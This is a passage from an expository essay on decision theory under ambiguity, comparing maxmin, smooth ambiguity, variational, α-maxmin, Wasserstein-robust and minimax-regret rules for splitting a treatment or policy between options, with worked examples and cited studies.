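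The reversal cannot happen in the hospital example if each patient either recovers or doesn't. Any two risk models with different recovery rates then pass the test, because the better model makes the good outcome more likely and the bad outcome less likely. The reversal also cannot happen when welfare under each risk model is a straight line in x and the incumbent yields the same under all of them. The worse risk model for any split is then the one under which B yields less, so putting extra weight on it can only reduce B's share. Gollier's example depends on the kink in the investor's utility.

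Gollier also solves one well-behaved case exactly. Returns are normally distributed with variance σ², and the investor is unsure of their mean, with a best guess of m and a variance of σ₀² around it. With constant risk aversion R and a suitable φ, the amount invested is

m / [R(σ² + (1 + γ)σ₀²)],

where γ measures ambiguity aversion. It multiplies only σ₀², the variance that comes from not knowing the right risk model. If the two variances are equal, raising γ from 0 to 8 cuts the investment to a fifth.

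Fixed costs can make splitting worse than keeping everyone on the incumbent. A hospital that adopts a new drug may have to train staff and set up a supply however few patients receive it. Gollier notes that with a fixed cost of entry, greater ambiguity aversion makes entry less likely whatever the return distributions. In the recovery example, the split was worth only 0.01 more than keeping everyone on A, so the planner would not split if the fixed cost were equivalent to losing slightly more than one recovery per hundred patients.

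### Hedges and familiar options

Suppose a second newcomer, C, does well exactly when B does badly, so 80 per cent of patients recover on C if the pessimists are right about B and 30 per cent if the optimists are. If only one newcomer is available alongside A, the largest share of patients it can get shrinks as ambiguity aversion grows. If both are available, the planner can give half the patients B and half C, and 55 per cent will recover under either risk model. This split removes the ambiguity, and no allocation has a higher average recovery rate, so every planner with a strictly concave φ should choose it and drop A, the well-understood option.

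In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analyse an experiment in which people could hedge in this way. Each of 154 participants divided a budget among three securities 50 times, with each security paying out in a different state. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities adding up to two thirds. Buying equal amounts of the two uncertain securities removed all the ambiguity, but at most prices it meant giving up the chance to buy more of the cheaper one. The average participant was only mildly ambiguity averse, and people varied a great deal. A model that allows for ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 43 per cent of participants, and a model with a single set of probabilities better explained those of 45 per cent, so many people evidently would not pay much to hedge against ambiguity.

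When the uncertain option does not hedge the familiar one, ambiguity aversion usually favours the familiar one. *Portfolio Allocation Problems between Risky and Ambiguous Assets* (Asano and Osaki, 2017) gives the example of a firm dividing its budget between an existing business and a new one. The paper assumes independent returns and uses the smooth rule. If the risk models for the new business satisfy the likelihood-ratio condition, an ambiguity-averse firm spends less on the new business than an ambiguity-neutral firm does. The paper warns that this result can reverse if the returns are dependent. The firm as a whole may then do better under a risk model in which the new business earns less, for instance if the new business earns its money when the existing one is struggling.

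Asano and Osaki use the same reasoning to explain *home bias*, the tendency of investors to hold more domestic shares than standard theory recommends. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Underdiversification*, Guidolin and Liu (2016) also find that smooth ambiguity aversion produces a strong home bias in a model of US investors.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles* measured ambiguity aversion in a representative survey of US households, using questions based on Ellsberg's urns. More ambiguity-averse households held less foreign stock and more stock in their own employers, and those that owned shares had less diversified portfolios. Bianchi and Tallon (2017), in *Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices*, matched survey answers to investment records and found that ambiguity-averse investors bore more risk because they diversified less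 and relied more on the domestic stock market.

Farmers face a similar choice when deciding whether to plant a new crop. *Ambiguity aversion*, a review of sixty years of research, cites a study in Laos in which ambiguity-averse farmers were less likely to plant new varieties of rice. These findings are all correlations, and people may also prefer familiar options because they know more about them. *The home bias and the local bias* treats ambiguity aversion as only part of the explanation, alongside investors' competence and experience.

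In a 1934 letter, Keynes advised putting fairly large sums into a few businesses that one knows something about, and called it a mistake to think that spreading money over unfamiliar ones limits risk. *Keynes Meets Markowitz* (Boyle, Garlappi and colleagues, 2010) works out when an ambiguity-averse investor should follow this advice. The investor in the model estimates each asset's average return from past data, then subtracts a safety margin that is smaller for familiar assets. If the assets are otherwise alike and equally unfamiliar, the investor spreads money evenly across them.

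Small differences in familiarity can upset this balance. Using figures calibrated to the US stock market, Boyle and colleagues consider an investor who lowers the estimated average return by 0.75 standard errors for one familiar share and by 1 for the market as a whole. This investor puts 20 per cent of their stock holdings in the familiar share and 80 per cent in the market. If the margin for the market rises to 1.5, all their stock holdings go into the familiar share, and if it is 2 for both, they buy neither. The smooth rule always puts some money in an uncertain asset with a better average than a safe one. This investor may buy none of it, because they judge each asset by a pessimistic estimate rather than an average over the possibilities.

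## Worst-case rules: when they split and when they refuse

A planner who distrusts the model weights can leave them out altogether. Under *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, the planner scores each allocation by its expected welfare under the least favourable risk model:

score = the minimum, over the risk models on the list, of expected welfare.

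The planner then picks the allocation with the highest score. In the two-model example, a larger share x for B lowers welfare under M1 and raises it under M2, so the lower of the two figures is highest where they meet:

10 − 6x = 2 + 5x, and so x = 8/11 ≈ 0.73.

Welfare is then about 5.64 whichever risk model is right. An even split guarantees only 4.5, putting everything into B guarantees 4, and putting everything into A guarantees 2.

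Klibanoff and colleagues prove that maxmin is the limit of the smooth rule as ambiguity aversion grows without bound, which is why B's share under the exponential φ approached 8/11. A maxmin planner gives B that share whether M2 has a weight of 50 per cent or 1 per cent, as long as M2 is on the list. B's share therefore depends on which risk models the planner lists. Klibanoff and colleagues object that the list can mix up the planner's evidence with the planner's caution. An agency that acts as though it had a longer list than another may have weaker evidence, or it may be more cautious.

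Under *certainty independence*, one of the rule's axioms, mixing two options with the same sure amount never changes which one the planner prefers. B's share therefore stays at 8/11 if everyone becomes better off by the same amount or if all the stakes double.

### When the options' values vary separately

In both M1 and M2, a good result for one option comes with a bad result for the other, but the evidence often doesn't support such a link. Manski notes that research based on weak assumptions generally yields bounds rather than exact predictions. Suppose one study puts A's welfare between 2 and 10, another puts B's between 4 and 7, and nothing connects the two. The planner then has to allow for the case where A yields 2 and B yields 4.

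In that case a split yields 2(1 − x) + 4x = 2 + 2x. This is the worst case for every x, because neither option can fall below its lower bound. The yield rises with x, so the maxmin planner puts everything on B, which guarantees at least 4.

When the ranges are separate, maxmin compares only the two lower bounds. It assigns the whole deployment to the option with the higher one, and a split is as good only if they tie. The upper bounds do not matter, so the planner would still put everything on B even if A could yield up to 1,000 instead of 10.

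The shape of the set of risk models therefore matters more than its size. Picture each risk model as a point on a graph, with A's welfare on one axis and B's on the other. M1 and M2 are opposite corners of a rectangle. Adding every point in the half of the rectangle above the diagonal between them would leave B's share at 8/11, but adding the single point where A yields 2 and B yields 4 ends the split. A milder joint failure, where A yields 2 and B yields 5, only changes the proportions, to 8/9 for B and 1/9 for A.

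### A known incumbent, with and without data

If option A yields a under every risk model and B's lowest yield is b₀, then giving B a share x of the deployment scores a + (b₀ − a)x. B therefore gets nothing if even one risk model ranks it below A, and everything otherwise.

In the hospital example (50 per cent recovery on A, 30 or 80 per cent on B), a maxmin planner gives B to nobody, even if the optimists predict that everybody on B would recover or hardly anyone believes the pessimists. The smooth rule always assigned some patients to B.

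One might expect a good trial to change the planner's mind. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show that for a large class of problems it need not. Their planner chooses in advance how the share of a new policy will depend on the data. The data are normally distributed, and even an unlimited amount might not show which policy is better. The planner judges each plan by its expected welfare in the worst possible state of the world. Ignoring the data and keeping the status quo is then an optimal plan, if two conditions hold:

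- in some state, the new policy is no better than the status quo;
- the status quo's lowest welfare across those states is as low as its lowest welfare across all states.

The proof uses the fact that no plan can beat the status quo in a state where the new policy is no better. So no plan can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest welfare in such states, and keeping the status quo guarantees that amount. When the status quo's welfare is known, the second condition holds automatically.

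Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a government deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. Under maxmin, never adopting the policy is optimal, however impressive the foreign results. If the policy is harmful, a government that responds to the data will sometimes adopt it because of a lucky result abroad. Never adopting it avoids this loss, and a maxmin planner gives no credit for the gains in states where the policy helps.

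If both options could be arbitrarily bad, every plan is usually optimal under a worst-case rule, so the rule gives no guidance. Savage complained about this kind of extreme pessimism in 1951, and Montiel Olea and colleagues study minimax regret instead.

### Certified decisions

The theorem is about a planner who guards against every state before seeing any data. Statisticians often use the data to narrow down the possibilities first, then prepare for the worst of what is left. Andrews and Chen (2025) analyse this approach in *Certified Decisions*. An analyst recommends an action and attaches a certificate, an upper limit on the loss that holds with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. One way to produce a certificate is to take the worst loss over a confidence set, a range of possibilities constructed to contain the truth with that probability.

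Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, the incumbent has a known loss C, and certificates fail with probability e. A planner who adopts a recommendation only when its certificate is no higher than C has an expected loss of at most C + e(1 − C). In the hospital example, if the loss is the fraction of patients who don't recover, C is 0.5. With 95 per cent certificates, the expected loss is then at most 0.525, or 2.5 more unrecovered patients per hundred than with the incumbent.

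A planner who cares only about the worst case would refuse even that and always keep the incumbent. Andrews and Chen therefore consider one who minimises a mixture:

(1 − ω) × expected loss under the planner's own beliefs + ω × expected loss in the worst case.

The worst case ranges over every situation consistent with the certificate's guarantee. Andrews and Chen solve the problem for a planner who bases adoption on the certificate alone, expects higher losses when certificates are higher, and is optimistic about a recommendation certified at exactly C. Such a planner may never adopt anything. Otherwise, the planner always adopts when the certificate r is at most C, and never when r is so high that the planner's own expected loss is at least C. In between, the probability of adoption is

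q(r) = the smaller of 1 and (1 − C)t/(r − C),

where t falls, or at least does not rise, as ω increases. The formula puts a ceiling on q(r) × (r − C), the expected extra loss if the true loss is as high as a valid certificate allows. With C = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.05. The planner adopts for certain up to a certificate of 0.55 and with probability one half at 0.6.

Partial adoption arises here because the planner chooses responses to all possible certificates at once. If the planner chooses only a single share, the same mixture makes that share jump as ω changes. In the two-model example with equal weights, everything stays on A until ω reaches 1/11, and then B's share jumps to 8/11. In the hospital example, B gets every patient when ω is below 0.2 and none when it is above. Ellsberg proposed a similar mixture in 1961, with a best-guess distribution in place of the planner's beliefs.

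### Counting the best case as well

Another way to soften maxmin is to give some credit for the most favourable risk model. The *α-maxmin* rule does this with

score = α × lowest expected welfare + (1 − α) × highest expected welfare.

Setting α = 1 gives maxmin. Klibanoff and colleagues attach α to the best case instead, so their α equals 1 − α here. In the two-model example, everything goes to A if α is below 6/11, and B gets 8/11 if α is above it. No value of α makes any other share the unique best choice. With separate ranges, the planner never needs to split. Everything goes to A if α is below 0.6 and to B if it is above.

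*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses α-maxmin because it needs only a set of possible distributions, with no weights or penalties. That is useful when nobody can defend a particular set of weights. However, α does not cleanly measure caution, as Machina and Siniscalchi explain. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person with α = 2/3 who considers every mix possible values a bet on black as if the chance of winning were 2/9. A maxmin player who is sure that there are at least 20 balls of each uncertain colour values the bet the same way, so we cannot tell from their bets which of them is more cautious and which knows more.

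A more serious problem is that α-maxmin ignores everything between the extremes. Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate this with two options, f and g. Across four possible states of the world, f yields 1, 2, 3 and 4, while g yields 1, 1, 4 and 4. Each of four risk models gives a different state a 70 per cent chance and the others 10 per cent each.

| Risk model favours | Expected welfare of f | Expected welfare of g |
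|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| State 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| State 3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| State 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Both options have a worst case of 1.6 and a best case of 3.4, so they tie for every value of α. Every split between them ties too, so the planner has no reason to choose any particular share. Yet f depends much less on which risk model is right. With equal weights, both options average 2.5, and a smooth planner with any strictly concave φ puts everything on f. With a logarithmic φ, f is worth as much as a certain 2.41, and g as much as a certain 2.33.

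### Penalising implausible risk models

Maxmin treats a far-fetched risk model exactly like a well-supported one. *Variational preferences*, introduced by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini in 2006, allow for degrees of plausibility:

score = the minimum, over all probability distributions, of [expected welfare + penalty].

Machina and Siniscalchi describe this as a game against a malevolent Nature, who picks the distribution that hurts the planner most but incurs a larger penalty for choosing a less plausible one. The rule that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use for misspecification works this way, as does maxmin, where the penalty is zero for distributions on the list and infinite for all others.

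Suppose the planner finds M2 less credible than M1 and assigns it a penalty of k units of welfare. The score becomes the lower of 10 − 6x and 2 + 5x + k, and B's best share is (8 − k)/11. A penalty of 3 cuts B's share from 0.73 to 0.45, and a penalty of 8 or more puts the whole deployment on A.

Penalties also allow splits that maxmin rules out. In the example with separate ranges, a penalty of 1 on the case where both options do badly leaves A with an eighth of the deployment. In the hospital example, a penalty on the pessimistic risk model equivalent to ten recoveries per hundred patients gives B 20 per cent of the patients. The penalty is hard to choose, though, because a planner who cannot defend a weight of 30 per cent on the pessimistic model may find it just as hard to defend a penalty of ten recoveries.

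With a fixed penalty, the split also depends on the size of the stakes. If all the yields in the two-model example double while the penalty on M2 stays at 3, B's share rises from 0.45 to 0.59. Maccheroni and colleagues allow this by weakening certainty independence, so that adding the same welfare to every outcome still leaves the choice unchanged, but rescaling the stakes may change it.

*Multiplier preferences*, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed for economic policy, use one particular penalty. It is λ times the *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the penalty applies to departures from the model weights μ, the minimum works out as

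score = −λ ln[average, using μ, of exp(−expected welfare/λ)].

This rule ranks allocations the same way as the smooth rule with an exponential φ and θ = 1/λ, so the shares calculated earlier still apply. At each of those splits, Nature puts a weight of 5/11 on M1, which makes an averaging planner indifferent between A and B.

### Equal shares when ambiguity is very high

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) prove in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* that, as ambiguity grows, the best portfolio for a worst-case investor approaches equal shares of all N assets. This seems to contradict the all-in answers above.

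Their investor starts with one reference distribution for the returns on all the assets together, then considers every distribution within a distance κ of it. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The shares must add up to one, although they may be negative. The investor minimises the worst-case value of a convex risk measure, such as expected shortfall or the expected loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Under a technical condition on the risk measure, this worst-case value is

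risk under the reference distribution + Cκ‖w‖.

C is a constant that depends on the risk measure, and ‖w‖ measures how concentrated the portfolio is. In the simplest version, ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. For two assets, it is 1 when everything goes into one asset and 0.71, its minimum, when the split is even. When κ is large enough, the second term outweighs anything the investor knows about the individual assets.

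A forum post that applies the theorem to charitable giving, *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, drew comments suggesting that the result might depend on risk aversion. It does not have to. Suppose a planner cares only about expected welfare, and the reference figures are 6 for A and 5.5 for B. Worst-case welfare is then

6 − 0.5x − κ√(x² + (1 − x)²).

Everything stays on A until κ reaches 0.5. B's share is 31 per cent when κ is 1 and 46 per cent when κ is 5.

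The shape of the set again explains the result. On the graph of A's welfare against B's, the possible values form a disc of radius κ around the reference point. A can fall by the full κ only if B doesn't fall at all, and if they fall equally, each loses at most 0.71κ. Splitting therefore keeps the worst-case loss below the full κ that a planner risks by putting everything on one option. If A and B can instead each fall by up to κ separately, the disc becomes a square, with a corner where both lose the full κ. Worst-case welfare is then 6 − 0.5x − κ, so the planner puts everything on A however large κ is.

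The recommended split therefore depends heavily on the choice of distance. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) proves a similar equal-shares result for several ways of combining the errors in different assets into one distance, but not for the one that counts only the largest error, which would produce the square. Pflug and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't guarantee equal shares if the investor measures distance by relative entropy. In the two-model example, a multiplier planner's share for B approaches 8/11, not one half, as caution grows.

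Equal shares also require the options to be equally ambiguous. The forum post suggests, as a guess, that otherwise the shares might be inversely proportional to the ambiguity. The split is more lopsided than that for an ellipse, or stretched disc, the shape used in *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence* (2019). If the ellipse lines up with the axes, then as it grows the shares become inversely proportional to the squares of the possible errors. If B's possible error is twice as large as A's, for example, B's share approaches one fifth. As A's error shrinks to zero, so does B's limiting share, and the planner keeps A, the known incumbent.

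Research on portfolios has produced similar results. *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (2021) describes work by Paç and Pınar in which high ambiguity evens out the weights but also moves investors from ambiguous assets to unambiguous ones. In *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*, Carassus and Wiesel (2023) find that the best strategy approaches the smallest position the investor can take. That position is equal shares when the total holding of risky assets has to be positive, but no risky assets at all when the investor is free to hold only cash. The forum post argues similarly that keeping the money deserves only an equal share if its value to donors is as uncertain as that of the charities, but that a charity with robust evidence might deserve everything.

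The theorem has a further limit for a health agency, because recovery rates cannot fall below zero. Once the set is wide enough to include the possibility that nobody recovers on either treatment, every share has the same worst case, and the rule no longer favours an even split.

Very high ambiguity about every option may also be uncommon. Pflug and Pohl (2017) note in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization* that investors can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately. Pflug and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of why equal shares do so well in practice, but do not recommend equal shares in general. They cite a 2009 study by DeMiguel and co-authors in which no more sophisticated strategy consistently beat equal shares.

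The answer also depends on how the planner lists the options. Pflug and colleagues cite experiments by Benartzi and Thaler in which people choosing pension investments put more into shares because the menu contained more share funds. Similarly, if a health agency listed two brands of treatment A separately alongside one other treatment and divided patients equally among the three options, two thirds of them would get A.

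## Minimax regret: the rule that usually splits

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, ranks allocations by how much welfare the planner could lose by choosing wrongly, whereas worst-case rules rank them by how low welfare could fall. The *regret* of an allocation under a risk model is how far its welfare falls short of that of the best allocation for that model. The planner picks the allocation whose largest regret across the risk models is smallest.

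In the two-model example, the best allocation under M1 gives everything to A and yields 10. Giving B a share x yields 10 − 6x, so the regret is 6x. Under M2, the best allocation gives everything to B and yields 7, while giving B a share x yields 2 + 5x.

| | Regret of all-in on A | Regret of all-in on B | Regret of a share x on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 6 | 6x |
| M2 | 5 | 0 | 5(1 − x) |

A larger x raises the regret under M1 and lowers it under M2, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

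6x = 5(1 − x), and so x = 5/11 ≈ 0.45.

Regret is then about 2.73 whichever risk model is right, compared with up to 5 for choosing only A and up to 6 for choosing only B. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests picturing the largest regret as the most a planner might have to pay if they had to compensate people for every wrong assignment.

Maxmin gave B a larger share, 8/11, and guaranteed 5.64. The minimax-regret split yields 7.27 under M1 and 4.27 under M2, so the planner accepts a lower guarantee to reduce regret if M1 is right. The two rules agree when the best achievable welfare is the same under every risk model. In x-pox, for example, the right treatment always saves everyone, so regret is the death rate, and both rules give each treatment to half the patients.

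Regret depends only on the differences between options. If everybody were 10 units better off under M2 whatever the planner did, the regrets in the table would not change. But a maxmin planner would then consider only M1 and put everything on A.

This leads to a general formula for two options, which Montiel Olea and colleagues credit to work by Manski from 2007. Let G be the most by which B could beat A, and L the most by which A could beat B. Then

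B's share = G/(G + L).

In the two-model example, G is 5 and L is 6. They stay the same if A's welfare can lie anywhere between 2 and 10 and B's anywhere between 4 and 7, with no link between them. A maxmin planner then puts everything on B, because both options might do badly at once, with A yielding 2 and B yielding 4. That case hardly matters to a minimax-regret planner, since the wrong choice there loses at most 2 in welfare.

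If A is a well-understood incumbent with welfare a, and B's welfare lies between b₀ and b₁, the formula for B's share becomes (b₁ − a)/(b₁ − b₀). In the hospital example, where half of patients recover on A and either 30 or 80 per cent recover on B, B gets 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent of patients. Manski (2009) describes this share as a balance between the innovation's upside potential and its downside risk in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*.

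### Why two options lead to a split

Manski proves that minimax regret splits more generally. Suppose that each of two options, A and B, is strictly better than the other under some risk model. As B's share rises from 0 to 1, the largest regret among the models that favour A rises from zero, while the largest regret among the models that favour B falls to zero. If both change continuously, they cross exactly once, at a share strictly between 0 and 1. Minimax regret chooses that share, because less B would raise the largest regret among the models that favour B, and more B would raise it among the models that favour A.

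Manski's result holds for any increasing welfare function, including a straight line, whereas the smooth rule recommends a split only if φ is concave, and not always then. The shape of the welfare function still affects the proportions. If welfare is the logarithm of the recovery rate, B's share in the hospital example falls from 60 to 48 per cent, because losses from a low recovery rate count for more. *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture* (Manski 2009) extends the result to a large class of problems in which one person's treatment affects another's outcome.

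The calculation does not weight the risk models by how likely they are. This is politically useful because groups that disagree about which model is likely to be right can still agree on a split, provided they accept the same list of models. But the planner also ignores evidence that makes a model less likely without ruling it out. B gets 60 per cent of the hospital's patients whether nine in ten experts side with the optimists or with the pessimists.

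### A third option can end the split, or change it

Manski's proof depends on the two regrets crossing once as a single share varies, and a single share can't describe a split among three options. His counterexample adds an option C that yields the same as the minimax-regret split between A and B under every risk model, so putting everything on C does as well as splitting. In the two-model example, C would yield 7.27 under M1 and 4.27 under M2.

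A slightly better C breaks the tie. If it yields 7.5 under M1 and 4.5 under M2, its regret is 2.5 under both, and putting everything into C becomes the only solution. C is not the best option under either risk model, but it is close to the best under both. When a compromise option like this already exists, a planner may not need to create one by splitting.

Extra options also cause a more troubling problem. Suppose that the third option is D, which yields nothing under M1 and 9 under M2. The planner gives D no share, because it would do too badly if M1 were right. Yet D raises the best achievable welfare under M2 from 7 to 9, and so raises the regret of A and B there by 2. The regrets now balance where

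6x = 7 − 5x, and so x = 7/11 ≈ 0.64.

Adding D raises B's share from 45 to 64 per cent, although D itself gets no share. If splitting is impossible, adding D reverses the choice between A and B. Going all-in on A has the smaller maximum regret without D (5, against 6 for B), but going all-in on B has the smaller one with D (6, against 7 for A). Adding an unused option can't change the choice under maxmin or the smooth rule, because each scores an allocation independently of the alternatives.

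A defender of minimax regret can reply that this is what caring about missed opportunities involves. With D available, a planner who relies on A when M2 is right has missed a chance to get 9 rather than 7. The reply is reasonable if D is a serious alternative. It is less convincing if an advocate of B can shift the deployment by proposing a risky option that everyone expects the planner to reject. A planner who uses the rule therefore needs to settle which options are feasible before calculating the shares.

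### A clean trial replaces the split with a threshold

So far the planner has had only a list of risk models. Suppose a hospital can first run a trial of B on randomly chosen patients, who either recover or don't, and that a large enough trial would reveal B's true recovery rate. The planner now chooses a plan that sets B's share for each possible trial result. The planner computes the plan's regret under a given recovery rate by averaging regret over the results the trial might produce.

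If welfare is linear, a 1956 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin rules out almost all splits. As Manski explains, for any plan that splits at more than one trial result, there is another that does at least as well under every possible recovery rate and better under some. The remaining plans give everybody A if the number of trial patients who recover is below a threshold, and everybody B if it is above. They can split only if the number is exactly at the threshold.

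Testing B on one patient is enough to end the split. Suppose that half of patients recover on A, and that B's recovery rate could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. With no data, minimax regret assigns B to half the patients, and the largest regret is 25 recoveries per hundred patients. After a trial on one patient, the plan with the smallest maximum regret is to give everyone B if that patient recovered and everyone A otherwise. The largest regret falls to about 6 recoveries per hundred. It occurs when B's true recovery rate is 25 or 75 per cent. At either rate, the trial leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time, and the wrong choice means 25 fewer recoveries per hundred.

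The criterion permits the seemingly reckless plan of treating a whole population based on one patient's result because the planner uses it to evaluate the plan before the trial. Chance variation in the result means that the planner would sometimes choose A and sometimes B, and averaging over those choices has the same effect as a split. Manski suggests that either small trials do transform the problem, or averaging regret over possible trial results is a less natural extension of the original idea than it seems.

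Planners who dislike this conclusion can change how they measure welfare or regret. If welfare is sufficiently concave in the recovery rate, splits reappear even after a clean trial. They also reappear if the planner squares regret before averaging, which penalises plans that occasionally go badly wrong. With a normally distributed estimate, B's share is then

1/(1 + exp(−2.46t)),

where t is the estimated advantage of B divided by its standard error. This is always a split, although often a lopsided one. An estimate one standard error above zero gives B about 92 per cent, and an estimate of zero gives it half.

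### The split returns when data cannot settle the question

Many disagreements between risk models would remain after a trial of any size, because the trial may have taken place in another country or enrolled only volunteers. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, describe the simplest version of this problem. The planner has an estimate of B's advantage over A, with a standard error of σ. Even without sampling error, the estimate might differ from B's advantage in the population of interest by up to k in either direction. More data would reduce σ but not k.

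The minimax-regret rule depends on which of these two problems is worse. If

k ≤ σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ,

the planner gives everyone B when the estimate is positive and everyone A when it is negative, exactly as if k were zero. If k is larger, the planner has to split for some estimates. Qiu and Stoye assemble this result from Stoye's work of 2012 and the later paper by Montiel Olea and colleagues.

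Suppose that a foreign trial suggests B would save 2 extra patients per hundred, with a standard error of 2. If the home population's true figure could differ from the foreign one by at most 2.5, everybody gets B. If it could differ by 4, one optimal rule gives B a share of

(estimate + k\*)/(2k\*),

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here k\* is a cut-off slightly smaller than k, which works out at about 3.76. B therefore gets 77 per cent of patients, and would get all of them if the estimate were above 3.76. As the standard error shrinks to zero, k\* approaches k, and the formula becomes the one for two options with no data. B's share is then 75 per cent.

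The rule ignores a possible error of 2.5 completely but splits for a possible error of 4 because chance variation in the estimate can already provide a hedge. It does so when the standard error is large relative to k, as with the single trial patient. When k is large relative to the standard error, the estimate varies too little to provide that hedge, so the planner has to hedge deliberately by splitting.

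Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when k is large enough relative to σ, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret. Among the optimal rules that respond to the data in a regular way, the formula above splits for the narrowest range of estimates, so it suits a planner who finds splits awkward to administer. Another optimal rule, which Kohei Yata derived in 2021 for a broader class of problems, always leaves at least a few patients on each treatment. With a k of 4 and an estimate of 4 patients per hundred, the first rule gives everyone B and the second keeps about 5 per cent on A. A planner therefore needs some further reason to choose between them.

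Yata's framework also covers planners with several estimates, such as trial results from different countries. The optimal rules that Montiel Olea and colleagues derive use only the result from the country most similar to the planner's own if the effects in those two countries might differ by more than 1.25 times that result's standard error. If the possible difference is smaller, the planner may also give some weight to other countries that are similar enough.

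All of this assumes normally distributed estimates. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, show that the same condition holds approximately in large samples from other distributions. The usual approximation lets the sample grow while k stays fixed, which would make statistical error disappear and leave nothing to trade off. They therefore let k shrink at the same rate as the standard error. For a planner with so much data that only k matters, they recommend inserting the estimate into the formula for the no-data case.

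Qiu and Stoye apply the threshold and the split to a Colombian programme that subsidised higher education for students who met requirements on ability and family wealth. The question was whether to raise the ability requirement. Data from the programme show the effect of a subsidy on students at the old cut-off, but not on abler students who would also lose it. Extrapolating from the cut-off suggests a higher requirement would lose about $6,350 per affected student, with a standard error of about $1,100.

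For a rise of 8 points, extrapolation could be off by at most about $2,900, and the rule keeps the current requirement. For a rise of 38 points, the answer depends on how quickly the subsidy's effect might change with ability. Under the most restrictive of three assumptions, the rule still rejects the rise. Under the other two, it gives the higher requirement a share of 11 or 24 per cent. Qiu and Stoye chose the three assumptions without firm evidence and acknowledge that the exercise involves leaps of faith, so the split depends on a judgement about k that can't be settled from the data.

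### Climate policy: a compromise without a split

Planners can use minimax regret for decisions they cannot divide. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) propose it as an alternative to averaging the predictions of different climate models. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for choosing the weights for that average.

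DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, add disagreement about the discount rate, the annual rate at which a planner marks down future costs. They combine six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, to get 42 possible states of the world. For each state, they calculate the path of emissions cuts that minimises the combined cost of the cuts and climate damage. Adding the option of doing nothing gives 43 candidate policies. They calculate the regret of every policy in every state.

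The table shows the largest regret for four of the policies, in the study's units of discounted cost, under its middle assumptions about costs and damages.

| Policy | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| Best for a 2% rate and the IPSL climate model | 0.27 |
| Best for a 1% rate and the most sensitive climate model | 0.53 |
| Best for a 7% rate and the least sensitive climate model | 13.5 |
| No emissions cuts | 44.2 |

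The policy in the first row has the smallest maximum regret of all 43. The IPSL model, from a French institute, predicts the second-highest warming for a given amount of carbon. The rule selects an ambitious policy because cutting emissions too much wastes some money, but cutting them too little could be far more expensive if the discount rate should have been low and the climate is sensitive.

DeCanio and colleagues repeat the exercise for nine combinations of assumptions about costs and damages. A policy designed for a 2 per cent discount rate has the smallest maximum regret in all nine. Even if the most sensitive climate model is right, the chosen policy keeps peak warming below 2°C in seven of the nine cases, and the highest peak is 2.66°C.

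Each of these policies is a single path of emissions cuts for the whole world, and the planner picks one, so none of them is a split. In his 2009 paper, Manski explains that splitting would not work here because, even if governments imposed different rules on different emitters, everyone would still live with the combined effect on one climate. The study shows that minimax regret favours a policy that is never disastrously wrong, but it does not show that the rule favours diversification.

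The results also depend on simplifications. The study assumes high emissions without climate policy, but Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, calls the appropriate baseline highly uncertain. He is more concerned that the study measures welfare by gross world product, which ignores how gains and losses are distributed among people.

### Extreme risk models

The climate study also shows how much a single extreme case can matter. Every policy designed for a discount rate of 3 per cent or more has its largest regret in the same state out of 42, the one that combines the lowest discount rate with the most sensitive climate model. DeCanio and colleagues chose 1 per cent as the lowest rate partly because their optimisation problem has no solution at zero. A different lower limit would have changed these regrets and could have changed the recommended policy.

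Critics of minimax regret often object to this dependence on extremes. Opocher notes that the cases that determine the largest regret are often implausible in practice. One remedy he suggests is to recalculate the worst case after seeing the data, using only the possibilities that remain. This resembles the confidence sets behind certified decisions, and the planner may likewise discard the true state.

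With two options, minimax regret is less sensitive than maxmin to a single extreme risk model. If someone adds a risk model to the hospital example under which nobody recovers on B, B's share falls from 60 to 37.5 per cent. Under maxmin, a single risk model that ranks B slightly below A is enough to give B nothing. Minimax regret still gives B a share because it also counts what the planner would lose by neglecting B. In this example, a far-fetched prediction can reduce B's share only so far, because recovery rates cannot fall below zero. If B's possible losses have no such limit, a bad enough prediction can push its share as close to zero as you like.

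A planner can reduce the problem by requiring evidence for every risk model on the list. This brings back some of the judgement about plausibility that the rule was supposed to avoid, but deciding whether a model is credible enough to include is easier than agreeing on its exact probability.

### Treating identical people differently

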